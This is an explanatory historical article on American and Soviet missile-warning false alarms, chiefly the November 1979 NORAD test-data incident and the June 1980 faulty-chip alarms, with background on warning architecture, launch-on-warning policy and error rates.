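# False alarms in American and Russian missile-warning systems, 1979–1995

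## How missile warning worked

A missile-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that warns a government of nuclear missiles in flight. The United States and the Soviet Union began building such systems around 1960, and both have had false alarms, or reports of an attack when none is under way. Four are well known, and neither country fired a missile in response to any of them. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared as a real one on displays in the American command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. In June 1980 a faulty circuit in the same complex sent out false reports of missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported launches from the United States, and in January 1995 Russian radar crews picked up a Norwegian research rocket and could not at first rule out an attack.

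The errors arose at different points in the chain from sensor to head of state. How dangerous each one was depended a good deal on where it arose and who could still notice it.

### From the launch to the command posts

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms of June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), is the fullest public account of the American warning system. It divides the system into sensors, computer centres with their communication lines, and command posts.

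A ballistic missile burns its motors for the first few minutes of flight and coasts for the rest. While the motors burn, the exhaust plume is hot enough for an infrared satellite to detect. In its timeline of a Russian attack on the United States, Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, puts detection at about one minute after launch and the length of the burn at four to seven minutes. The American Defense Support Program satellites of the 1970s worked on the same principle, and the warning system compared each new infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Once the motors stop, there is no plume to detect, so radar has to take over. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) stood in Greenland, England and Alaska, facing the routes that Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, fired from land) would take. Submarine-launched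 ballistic missiles (SLBMs) could come from other directions, so newer radars called Pave Paws, in Massachusetts and California, covered the Atlantic and Pacific, and two older radars in the southern states covered the Gulf of Mexico. Another radar in North Dakota would have tracked ICBMs near the end of their flight.

An ICBM needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning and BMEWS about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records on the American alarms. Hart and Goldwater gave no flight time for submarine missiles, saying only that it could be short and less than an ICBM's. An American coastal warning system of the 1960s could give three to seven minutes' warning of a launch from just offshore. Radar detects a missile only after it has flown some way, so the whole flight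 would have lasted somewhat longer, perhaps ten minutes. A missile launched from further out would have taken longer to arrive.

Most of the data from these sensors went to the Cheyenne Mountain headquarters of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assessed missile warnings. NORAD's computer system, called 427M, had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress. The communications segment received messages from outside, formatted them and routed them. A second segment turned sensor data into warning displays and outgoing warnings, and a third tracked objects in orbit. GAO considered the communications segment the most critical element because it controlled all the traffic, and NORAD ran a second computer there as a standby.

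The processed warning went from Cheyenne Mountain to three other American command posts. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had its post at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) was in the Pentagon, and its backup was at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. NORAD sent messages continuously over the lines to these posts, even when it had nothing to report, so that each post could see that its line was working.

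The satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two separate displays of a submarine attack, one fed directly by the sensors and the other by NORAD's computers. BMEWS and the remaining radars sent their data only to NORAD, and the other posts received NORAD's version.

The arrangement also separated the people who judged whether an attack was under way from those who would respond to it. Hart and Goldwater asked officers and officials whether SAC should do both jobs and found nobody in favour, though they noted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally. They recommended keeping the jobs separate.

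### The three conferences

When data looked threatening, or merely ambiguous, the four posts joined a formal conference call. There were three kinds, in ascending order.

The missile display conference was a call among duty officers to evaluate a sensor's readings. Officers held well over a thousand in 1979. They also held one when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. The conference ended when NORAD's commander-in-chief judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. SAC did not have to wait for that judgement. In June 1980, its duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack, so engines could be running before the evaluation was properly under way.

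If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in people senior to the duty officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. They had to determine what kind of threat it was and order survival measures, which protected forces without sending them to attack. These included starting bomber engines and launching airborne command posts that could direct the forces if the ground posts were destroyed. Some of these measures followed routinely from the conference. Under the 1977 White House procedures, the president did not yet join the call, but a NORAD assessment of "medium" or "high" immediately moved it to the top level.

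That top level was the missile attack conference, which brought in all the senior leaders, including the president. His presence mattered because, according to the National Park Service's missile history *Countdown to Doomsday*, only he could authorise a launch. Hart and Goldwater stated in October 1980 that no such conference had ever taken place.

Most of the early steps in an alert were reversible by design. Bombers on the ground had a few minutes to escape a submarine-launched missile, so SAC's commander had authority to get crews moving on thin evidence. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice as prudent, noting that senior civilian and military leaders would have to take many further steps before a bomber with its engines running was sent to attack. Bombers could turn back even after takeoff, but ICBMs could not be recalled, and this difference recurs throughout the American debate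 about when to launch them.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The term often appears alongside "launch under attack," which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined identically. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) distinguished between the two. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, SAC used "launch under attack" to mean waiting until someone had confirmed the attack, but not until it had caused massive destruction.

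*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a navy lieutenant's master's thesis that modelled the American system, found accidental war not very probable under a policy of launch under attack and significantly more likely under launch on warning. But the definitions of launch on warning that Marsh collected differed. One was firing whenever a signal could not be shown to be harmless, and another was firing only on reliable evidence of an attack. A false alarm that puzzled everyone for ten minutes would lead to war only under the first definition.

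Launching on warning was attractive because ICBMs sat in fixed silos, which an attacker could target. Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who briefed President Eisenhower in 1959, saw that an infrared warning might allow the missiles to be launched before the attack destroyed them. Harold Brown, a former Secretary of the Air Force who later became Secretary of Defense, argued in 1970 that the mere possibility of such a launch would make an attack on the Minuteman fields look unwise to Soviet planners. As Congress debated how to protect ICBMs, the Congressional Research Service (1981) listed launching on warning among nine proposals, along with shuttling missiles between shelters and carrying them on aircraft or small submarines.

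The president would have had only minutes to decide whether to launch Minuteman missiles before incoming ICBMs struck. A 1975 RAND study, later published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that the Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after his decision. If he waited for BMEWS to confirm the satellite reports, about 15 minutes would remain before impact. Subtracting the seven leaves eight minutes to evaluate the radar data, reach the president, brief him and let him decide. Acting on the satellite reports alone would have given him another ten to fifteen minutes, but he would have had to rely on one kind of evidence. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, recalled that the usual estimate of the president's decision time in 1979 was three to seven minutes, which is roughly consistent with this calculation. The calculation covers only ICBMs, and submarine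 missiles arriving first could have destroyed many of the radars and command posts on which it depends.

A National Security Council study from around 1960, during the "missile gap" scare, questioned whether information from a warning system alone should ever be enough for the United States to fire missiles it could not recall. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, reportedly told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to survive an attack. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, thought launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House staff, wanted to remove the recently added launch-under-attack option from the war plan. He did not think the warning systems were good enough to establish that American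 ICBMs were under attack, and he added that the American missiles would be hitting empty silos.

Odom lost, and launch on warning remained an option. A directive issued under President Reagan set the policy that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but should leave Soviet planners strongly uncertain about what it would do. During the false alarms, therefore, prompt launch was a choice that the forces had prepared and trained for, but it was not automatic.

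### The Soviet counterpart

The Soviet Union planned a system with the same main parts but had more trouble building it. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the design to 1972. Infrared satellites would detect launches from American territory, and a ring of radars around the Soviet Union would provide a second layer based on different physics. The satellite system, Oko, went on full duty only in 1982, after years of spacecraft failures and software problems. It monitored the American ICBM fields at a grazing angle and did not cover submarine launches. Its satellites sent their images to a control station, Serpukhov-15, southwest of Moscow. Warnings then passed through the early-warning command to the General Staff, the military's central planning and command body, which had the link to the political leader. It is uncertain how much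 weight leaders gave to a warning, because Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to that strategy as the sensors improved. Podvig doubts that warning had so large a role, because the system never covered every possible launch area and the practical requirement was to detect an attack big enough to threaten Soviet retaliation, which a single missile could not do.

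### Thresholds and base rates

A missile-warning system can give a false alarm or miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wrote that various phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground look much like a missile plume in the infrared, so a satellite system sensitive enough to catch every launch will also pick up many of them. The balance between these two errors depends on the detection threshold, the level a signal must reach before the system treats it as a possible missile.

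In an invented example, a computer scores every heat source by how closely it resembles a missile plume. Harmless sources score 0 on average and real launches score 3, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold can separate all the launches from all the harmless sources.

| Threshold | Launches missed, per 1,000 | False alarms, per 1,000 harmless sources |
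|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 159 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 159 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 309 |

Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 0.5 eliminates nearly all the misses but multiplies the false alarms by more than thirteen. Marsh described the same trade-off in the final decision, between failing to retaliate against a real attack and retaliating against an imaginary one. She held that nobody can reduce one error without increasing the other, which is true as long as the evidence stays the same. A better sensor moves the two curves further apart, so both errors can be reduced at once.

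The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen. Suppose a system detects 99 of every 100 attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 270 years, there would be one attack and about 100 false alarms on average. Only about one alarm in 100 would therefore be real, even though the system is fairly good.

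If a grave crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 a day, an alarm would be about as likely to be real as false, even though the sensors were just as accurate as before. This is why Nitze's worry about crises makes sense. The result is also uncomfortable, because nobody can measure the base rate of nuclear attack. An officer judging an alarm has to estimate it himself from the news, his briefings and what he thinks of the other side.

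### Two sensors and one shared fault

To guard against false alarms, the United States used dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics should confirm a warning. These were normally infrared satellites and radars. Bright cloud may look like a missile's plume in satellite data, but radar would detect no missile there. Radars can also pick up echoes where there is no missile, as a BMEWS radar in Greenland did in 1960 when its signals bounced off the moon. In such a case, an infrared satellite would detect no matching plume.

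The rule is attractive because two mediocre sensors can be very reliable together. If each sensor errs once in 1,000 trials, and the errors are independent (an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely), the chance that both err in the same trial is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Requiring both satellites and radar to detect an attack increases the chance of missing a real one. If each sensor misses one real attack in 100, the rule will miss about two in 100, because a miss by either one is enough. The rule also delays confirmation, since BMEWS would have picked up an ICBM some ten minutes or more after the satellites did. It does not prevent false alarms from harmless rocket launches, because both sensors would correctly detect the rocket but could not determine the purpose of the launch.

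The more serious weakness is the assumption that the two streams of data are independent. Both pass through a computer that combines them and a line that carries the result. Suppose this shared equipment produces a false attack message once in 10,000 trials, which makes it ten times as reliable as either sensor. In a million trials, the sensors will err together once, and the shared equipment will err about 100 times. Nearly all false alarms would then come from the shared equipment, which dual phenomenology does not protect against. Adding more sensors would not prevent these alarms.

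In the American system, the shared equipment was the 427M computer system. The direct line from the satellites and Pave Paws protected against a fault there, because an officer who saw missiles on NORAD's display and none on the direct one had good reason to suspect the computers. The other posts had no second display for BMEWS, the radars that would have confirmed an ICBM attack, but they could telephone Cheyenne Mountain and ask what the sensors were showing there.

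## November 1979: a simulated attack appears as real at NORAD

On Friday, 9 November 1979, displays in the American command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack for a few minutes. The attack was a test scenario, and the alarm started in NORAD's computers while the sensors were working normally. The fullest account a senior official wrote at the time is a top-secret memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom (1979) forwarded it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in *NORAD False Alarm*, remarking that it added very little to what Brzezinski had already told the president but that Carter should have the chance to read it.

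### The morning of 9 November

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, timed the start of the alarm at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado (10:50 a.m. in Washington) in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his history of such incidents. Popular accounts often set it in the middle of the night. UPI (2019), for instance, described analysts at their monitors at 3 a.m., which is the hour of a telephone call to Brzezinski that probably took place in June 1980.

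NORAD was testing new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, it planned to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system, using hundreds of artificial launch messages. The 427M system was due in 1976 but, according to GAO, was still unfinished in 1981. Programmers were therefore developing and testing software inside the mountain, in the same installation NORAD used to watch for real missiles. NORAD's officers had seen the problem and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds, as they told Senator Hart at a briefing after the alarm.

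Part of the simulation then entered the live system. According to GAO, it entered through the segment that turned sensor data into displays and outgoing warnings, which explains why the error spread so far. The computers treated the simulated missiles as real and automatically sent warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the display was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations in the NMCC called a threat assessment conference. Within sixty seconds of the first alert, according to Brown's memorandum, officers at SAC and the NMCC had noticed details that did not fit a real attack, and NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies at about the same time.

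The test data flowed for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Ten fighters took off to defend against bombers. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off from Andrews Air Force Base, but without Carter or Brown aboard. The officers on the conference call judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Nobody convened a missile attack conference, the level at which Carter would have joined.

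The six-minute figure is Brown's. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes between the appearance of the data and NORAD's assessment that no strategic attack was under way. The two figures may refer to different decisions, one by the conference and one by NORAD. The headline of a collection of records that the National Security Archive published in 2020 probably dropped a "no", since according to it NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. The Foundation's entry has the same interval and almost the same words, but includes the "no", and an error in the headline is much more likely than Brown having seriously misinformed the president.

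### What is wrong with the "wrong tape"

Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had mistakenly loaded an exercise tape into the live computer. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright 2015) still attributed the alarm to a technician inserting a training tape.

The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), written to brief the NATO allies, describes how part of a recorded test scenario went out from NORAD to other commands. The simulation was meant to be running on the morning of the alarm, but its output mistakenly appeared on the regular warning display. The National Security Archive calls that transfer inexplicable.

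NORAD tried for four months to explain the false alarm. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), compared the review board to an aircraft accident board. The board concentrated on a piece of equipment called the Message Generator Recorder, but after a last test on 14 February 1980 it still could not reproduce the exact failure. Hartinger told the Air Force chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

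The distinction matters because the two causes need different remedies. Better labels and training would probably keep a technician from loading the wrong tape again. But if data can pass from a test computer to a live one by an unidentified route, the only dependable remedy is to keep the two computers apart. NORAD eventually did this by building a test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain.

### How the officers saw through it

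The test scenario was realistic. Wright describes an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, just the kind that American officers had practised responding to. It appeared at NORAD, SAC, the NMCC and the backup centre in Maryland, so no post could blame a fault in its own screens.

The false warnings caused by a faulty circuit in June 1980 were much easier to disbelieve than the simulated attack of November 1979. Hart and Goldwater found that officers dismissed the June warnings on three grounds: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. In November the pattern was logical and the posts were receiving the same attack, so the only one of these grounds left for doubt was the lack of sensor detections. An officer who telephoned another post and learned that it had the same missiles on its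 screen could easily have been persuaded, although this agreement confirmed nothing because all the posts were displaying the output of one computer system.

Officers at the other posts could tell that the attack was false because the simulation had entered the system downstream of the sensor inputs. They could compare NORAD's display with the satellites' direct feed, which showed no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

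Brown added that the satellites, their transmission links and the radars were all working normally. A broken sensor also produces a blank display, so the blank displays were very strong evidence against an attack only because the equipment was working. A working satellite system might fail to detect one missile among many, but it would hardly miss an entire attack.

In the first minutes, the satellites mattered more than the radars, at least for the land-based missiles. It was too early for BMEWS to have detected an ICBM, so the lack of a BMEWS report did not show that the ICBM warning was false. If the satellites had been out of order that morning, officers could still have used the radars to discredit the reported submarine attack, but they would have had to wait to do the same for the ICBMs.

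### How many missiles, and who was alerted

Sources give different figures for the size of the simulated attack, though most can be reconciled. The National Security Archive gives 1,400 missiles in the headline of its 2020 collection. Brown's figure of more than 200 covers only submarine missiles, so it could be part of that total. UPI and the Space Force both report hundreds, but the Space Force was counting launch messages, which may not correspond one for one to missiles. The much-quoted figure of 2,200 comes from Robert Gates's story of the night call to Brzezinski, and applying it to the November alarm would require better evidence. The best available total is therefore 1,400.

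Accounts conflict on whether the alarm reached the crews of nuclear bombers and missiles. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had gone into action and that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert for any nuclear force. The State Department told the allies the same, and added that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and turned back within a few minutes. But Wright says missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews were on their way to their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says the missile crews were on the highest alert and the bomber crews had boarded.

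These accounts are less independent than they seem. Wright was writing on the Union's own blog, so his account and the Union's are roughly one source. The State Department's briefing closely follows Brown's memorandum, including the six minutes and the praise for human judgement, so it adds little evidence. The Union also describes leaders deciding "against retaliation", but nobody on the call faced that choice because the president was not on it.

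Brown's account has the advantage that he wrote it within two weeks, in secret, to a president who could have asked his own staff for the facts. He also admitted to the fighters and the command plane, which he might have preferred to leave out. The bomber crews in the later accounts may come from June 1980, when SAC certainly did send crews to their aircraft.

But the events of June also give some reason to doubt him. If the standing instructions that got those crews moving already applied seven months earlier, it is odd that no crews responded to a display full of missiles. Perhaps the officers at SAC noticed the blank sensor displays so quickly that they held back. Or perhaps crews received a warning without a formal change in alert status, in which case Brown's statement was correct but incomplete. No bomber took off in either account, but it is still unclear what the crews did on the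 ground.

### Brezhnev's protest

The story was in the newspapers by 11 November. Two days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, visited Secretary of State Cyrus Vance with an oral message for Carter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Some American records date the visit to 14 November, but Vance (1979) reported it to Carter on the 13th. The visit was the last of six items in Vance's evening report, after others including the American hostages in Iran, the Rhodesia talks and medical teams for Nicaragua.

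Brezhnev described the false signal as "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He wanted such errors excluded, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He observed that American officials were blaming a computer, but that people had made the decisions that followed. He was also disturbed by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown, because it meant the world could come to the edge of war without the American president knowing.

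He seems to have been right that nobody told them. When Senator Hart asked NORAD's officers about this, they replied that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. Telling Carter sooner would not obviously have been safer, because a call in the first minute would have told him of an attack that his officers were already beginning to doubt.

In Washington, officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev was really worried. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, took the message as the start of a propaganda campaign and pointed out that the Soviet news agency TASS was now publishing the same line. NATO ministers were about to decide whether to place new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Odom expected Soviet agents to use the alarm to stir up opposition. Marshall Shulman, who advised Vance on Soviet affairs, thought it not very sensible to look for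 hidden motives. In a State Department memo (1979), he asked whether Americans would not also be concerned if they learned that a similar Soviet alarm had sent up a dozen planes. He added that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

Both views could be true, since a government can exploit a fear it also feels. But what the Soviets did next somewhat supports Shulman's reading.

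The American reply took three weeks. Odom had drafted a sharp one and Gates, then on the White House staff, a milder one, which Defense Department officials wanted to toughen. Shulman argued that there was no reason to send another protest, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside the report of that argument. The harder line won anyway, partly because, according to the National Security Archive, Vance mistakenly approved a draft that Shulman considered gratuitously insulting and did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a State Department official delivered the reply to the Soviet embassy, rather than Carter sending it as a letter to Brezhnev. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control.

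The Soviet government answered on 19 December, calling the reply unsatisfactory and maintaining that it had raised a "profound and natural concern", with no wish for polemics. The NATO ministers had already met in Brussels from 11 to 13 December, so the Soviet government had little reason to keep pursuing the protest privately if its only aim had been to influence that meeting.

### Was the system vindicated?

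Brown told Carter in a memorandum that the incident caused him real concern, that there had been several errors, and that the 427M system still had bugs. But he found the events reassuring overall. He thought the warning system was fundamentally sound because it corrected errors before they could spread dangerously and because people could overrule the computers. Brzezinski's summary for Carter reported Brown's conclusion that the system had been "vindicated", a word that somewhat understates Brown's concerns.

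The strongest evidence that the checks on the warning system worked comes from the first minute, when officers compared NORAD's version of events with the sensor data and began to doubt a very convincing false attack.

It is less clear that the system kept the error contained. Brown suggested telling Congress and the press that the incident had stayed entirely within the "command and control community". But ten fighters and the president's command plane had taken off, even though, by Brown's own timeline, officers had begun to notice anomalies within a minute. Brown acknowledged that the procedures for launching these aircraft needed work.

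One success is also weak evidence of how often such checks work. A procedure that failed one time in five would still have an 80 per cent chance of passing a single trial. Conditions on 9 November were favourable, because the sensors were working and no real Soviet missile was in flight. Sagan argued that the outcome could have been worse if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or with serious political tension, when officers might have been readier to launch bombers. Wright thinks tension with Moscow was low that week and that this helped people to be sceptical. The National Security Archive, however, describes relations as already difficult, and they worsened the following month when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

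Brown's weakest claim was his assurance to Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. But nobody knew at that point how the data had got through, and nobody ever found out.

*NORAD False Events* (1980), by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, records that test data was passed on as real on two consecutive days in March 1980. On 5 March the computer at the new Pave Paws radar in California, which was not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real, and the information went to NORAD. On 6 March, during a test involving a warning satellite, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position and sent out test data as genuine. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator, while William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering,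 blamed a wrong order from a ground station in the United States.

Each time, NORAD held a missile display conference and quickly established that there was no threat, and no forces reacted. This was largely because of the new precautions, especially on 6 March. The participants had received 72 hours' notice, a warning light was on in the NORAD command post, and they were already connected by telephone. They could recognise the test data because they were expecting a test. But the precautions had not kept the test data out of the live system, and Perry immediately sent an assistant secretary to NORAD to look for further remedies. On 14 March, eight days after the mistake with the switch, Hartinger wrote in his letter about the November alarm that "stringent safeguards" were now in place against a repetition.

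## June 1980: a faulty circuit reports missiles

Hartinger's safeguards covered tests but not parts that failed during normal operation. Less than three months later, early on 3 June 1980, a faulty part caused NORAD's equipment to start sending the other command posts reports of missiles that did not exist. It happened again on the afternoon of 6 June.

### The night of 3 June

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, the display in SAC's command post showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The number soon reached 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum in which Harold Brown explained the alarms to President Carter. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff said they had no sign of a launch.

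SAC's duty controller had standing instructions to act on any indication of an attack. Within two minutes of the first display, he sent the alert crews of the bombers, tankers and airborne command posts to their aircraft to start the engines. After the display cleared, SAC's commander had the engines shut down but kept the crews on board.

Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen filled again, this time with 2,020 ICBMs that BMEWS had supposedly detected. At twelve minutes, the NMCC's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The duty officer there called a missile display conference, and shortly afterwards his screen showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had apparently already landed.

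About ten minutes into that call he raised it to a threat assessment conference. This was odd because NORAD had already assessed the data as false during the earlier call, according to *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a NORAD talking paper with a minute-by-minute chronology. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make clear to everybody that there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference set off survival measures whatever the reason for calling it, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, staying up for several hours. Brown's explanation that Pacific Command launched the aircraft because the conference had begun seems sufficient, although the National Security Archive calls the reasons for the launch mysterious.

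The president's own airborne command post, at Andrews Air Force Base, taxied into position for takeoff. It went no further because the submarine missiles had by then vanished from the NMCC's screens and the senior watch officer there told the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet Carter read on 5 June. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. The *New York Times* also reported that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert and that submarine crews had heard of the warning, neither of which is in the fact sheet.

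### The second alarm

Carter wanted to know whether the two computer systems were connected and what had put the missiles on the displays. Brzezinski (1980) replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that the systems were connected, but that the connection had apparently not caused both to malfunction. No one yet knew why the missiles had appeared.

NORAD's engineers installed software to catch the error if it came back. They also set up the computers exactly as they had been on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the false data and trace its source. On the afternoon of 6 June they reproduced it, but the new software did not stop the false messages from going out. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and within seconds the NMCC's display showed 6 missiles and the one at the backup post in Maryland showed 2,020.

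SAC's crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines again. The NMCC called a missile display conference, and NORAD told the other posts that it had no confidence in the data. The call ended about four minutes after the first display. Nobody escalated it to a threat assessment conference this time, and the president's command post did not move, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) recorded the same day. But false numbers kept arriving for another ten minutes, and SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first display.

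Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that bomber crews had to start their engines in response to any warning because SAC now kept the bombers on the ground. In the 1950s and 1960s, it had kept some armed bombers in the air at all times.

This defence of SAC's actions is convincing for 3 June but less so for 6 June, when NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. Since the first alarm, the posts had kept a telephone line open to warn each other of false displays, so SAC could have checked with NORAD in seconds. Still, a controller who attributed every missile to the known fault would have missed a real attack during the tests. Brown shared this worry and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored.

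It would have been safer to take the suspect equipment off the live lines before experimenting with it. NORAD had a backup computer with different hardware and software, which lacked some of the displays used to assess an attack in detail but could do the essential work. NORAD switched to the backup on 6 June, after the second alarm.

### A message one digit away from an attack

The false numbers came from a communications multiplexer, a small computer that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages and sent them to the other posts. NORAD had one for each channel of its computer system, and the one for channel B was faulty.

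The multiplexer also produced NORAD's continuous line-check messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A failing chip in the multiplexer began to turn some of the zeros into 2s at random, in different parts of the message and on the lines to different posts.

In a simplified version of the message, each type of missile has a four-digit field. When no missiles are detected, SAC receives 0000 for both submarine missiles and ICBMs, and its officers know that the line is working. The table shows the effect of replacing some of the zeros in one field with 2s.

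| Digits received | How the display reads them |
|---|---|
| 0000 | No missiles |
| 0002 | 2 missiles |
| 0200 | 200 missiles |
| 0220 | 220 missiles |
| 2000 | 2,000 missiles |
| 2020 | 2,020 missiles |

Each of these five false numbers appeared on at least one display on 3 or 6 June. The National Security Archive illustrates the error with three digits, 000 becoming 002 or 200, but displaying 2,020 takes at least four digits.

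Four digits, each either 0 or 2, can make fifteen numbers other than zero. Twelve of them are 200 or more, because a 2 in either of the first two places adds at least 200. If the chip produced all fifteen equally often, four errors in five would look like a large attack. The 220 missiles reported as having "already impacted" may have a similar explanation. If the message also had a space for the time remaining until impact, a zero there would have meant that no time was left.

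Random 2s do not explain all the false missile counts. The 6 missiles on the NMCC's display could be the sum of three fields with a 2 in each, although that is a guess. The 9,000 missiles displayed at the backup post on 28 May, during a six-second false alarm that preceded those in June, are harder to explain this way.

The chip could cause a false alarm because NORAD checked the line day and night with messages in the same format as an attack warning. One wrong digit could turn a normal message into a report of an attack. If the messages had reported only the state of the line, a stray 2 would have made them unreadable or given the line a wrong status, and somebody would have called a technician. The Pentagon blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip, and NORAD later changed the format.

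The old design had some merit, because a line check that uses the attack format also tests whether an attack message would get through. A simpler check might succeed on a line that would garble a real warning. But the design could have kept this benefit without letting a single unchecked error turn a test message into a believable warning.

NORAD's staff could not see the false missiles, because missile data reached their screens by a route that bypassed the multiplexer. They also had no display of what the multiplexer was sending out. When SAC telephoned on 3 June, they could truthfully reply that they had no missiles, but they could not tell SAC that NORAD's own equipment was reporting 200. Hart and Goldwater describe the display conference continuing while all four posts tried to find out where the data was coming from. NORAD's inability to see the multiplexer's output must have made the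 search longer.

### Why the officers rejected the numbers

In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the Secretary of State that each alarm lasted about three minutes. According to Brown's chronology, the first lasted more than half an hour. Bartholomew probably confused the length of the alarms with the time officers took to recognise the data as false, which Brown put at two to three minutes.

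The strongest of their three reasons for doubt was that the sensors had detected nothing. This cast as much doubt on the false ICBMs as on the false submarine missiles. SAC could not check the 2,020 ICBMs on its screen directly against BMEWS, but it could check them against the satellites, which could hardly have missed 2,020 rocket motors.

The numbers also made no sense as an attack. On SAC's screen, two missiles became 200 in well under two minutes, then disappeared and were replaced by 2,020 of another type. A real attack might well grow quickly, but missiles in flight do not disappear and return as another type. The officers who saw 220 ICBMs displayed as having landed were in the Pentagon, which was still standing.

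Finally, the posts were receiving different numbers. While SAC's display showed thousands of missiles, the NMCC's at first showed none. This was a strong reason to doubt the warning, because NORAD was supposed to be sending every post the same information. The mismatch was partly luck, since the chip was corrupting each line separately. A fault slightly earlier, before the message went out to the posts, could have shown all of them the same 200 missiles. The sensors would still have contradicted the display, but the officers would have had one less reason to doubt it.

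Hart and Goldwater were satisfied with how the officers judged the data but less happy about what followed. They noticed "an air of confusion" after everyone had agreed that the data was wrong. A real attack could come just after stray data, while the posts were still looking for the fault. They doubted that any checklist could cover every such case, and asked whether controllers had enough training to balance checklists against their own judgement. The threat assessment conference on 3 June gives this concern some support. The duty officer was using a formal procedure to tell people that nothing was wrong, and an aircraft took off as a result.

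### The suspect chip

The chip cost 46 cents, and its price became the best-known fact about the alarms. The evidence that the chip had caused them was weaker than the publicity implied. On 14 June Gerald Dinneen, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for communications, told Brown that a task force had identified a suspect circuit as the most likely cause, though its members were not entirely certain. A few days later Dinneen briefed the press on the failure of the 46-cent chip.

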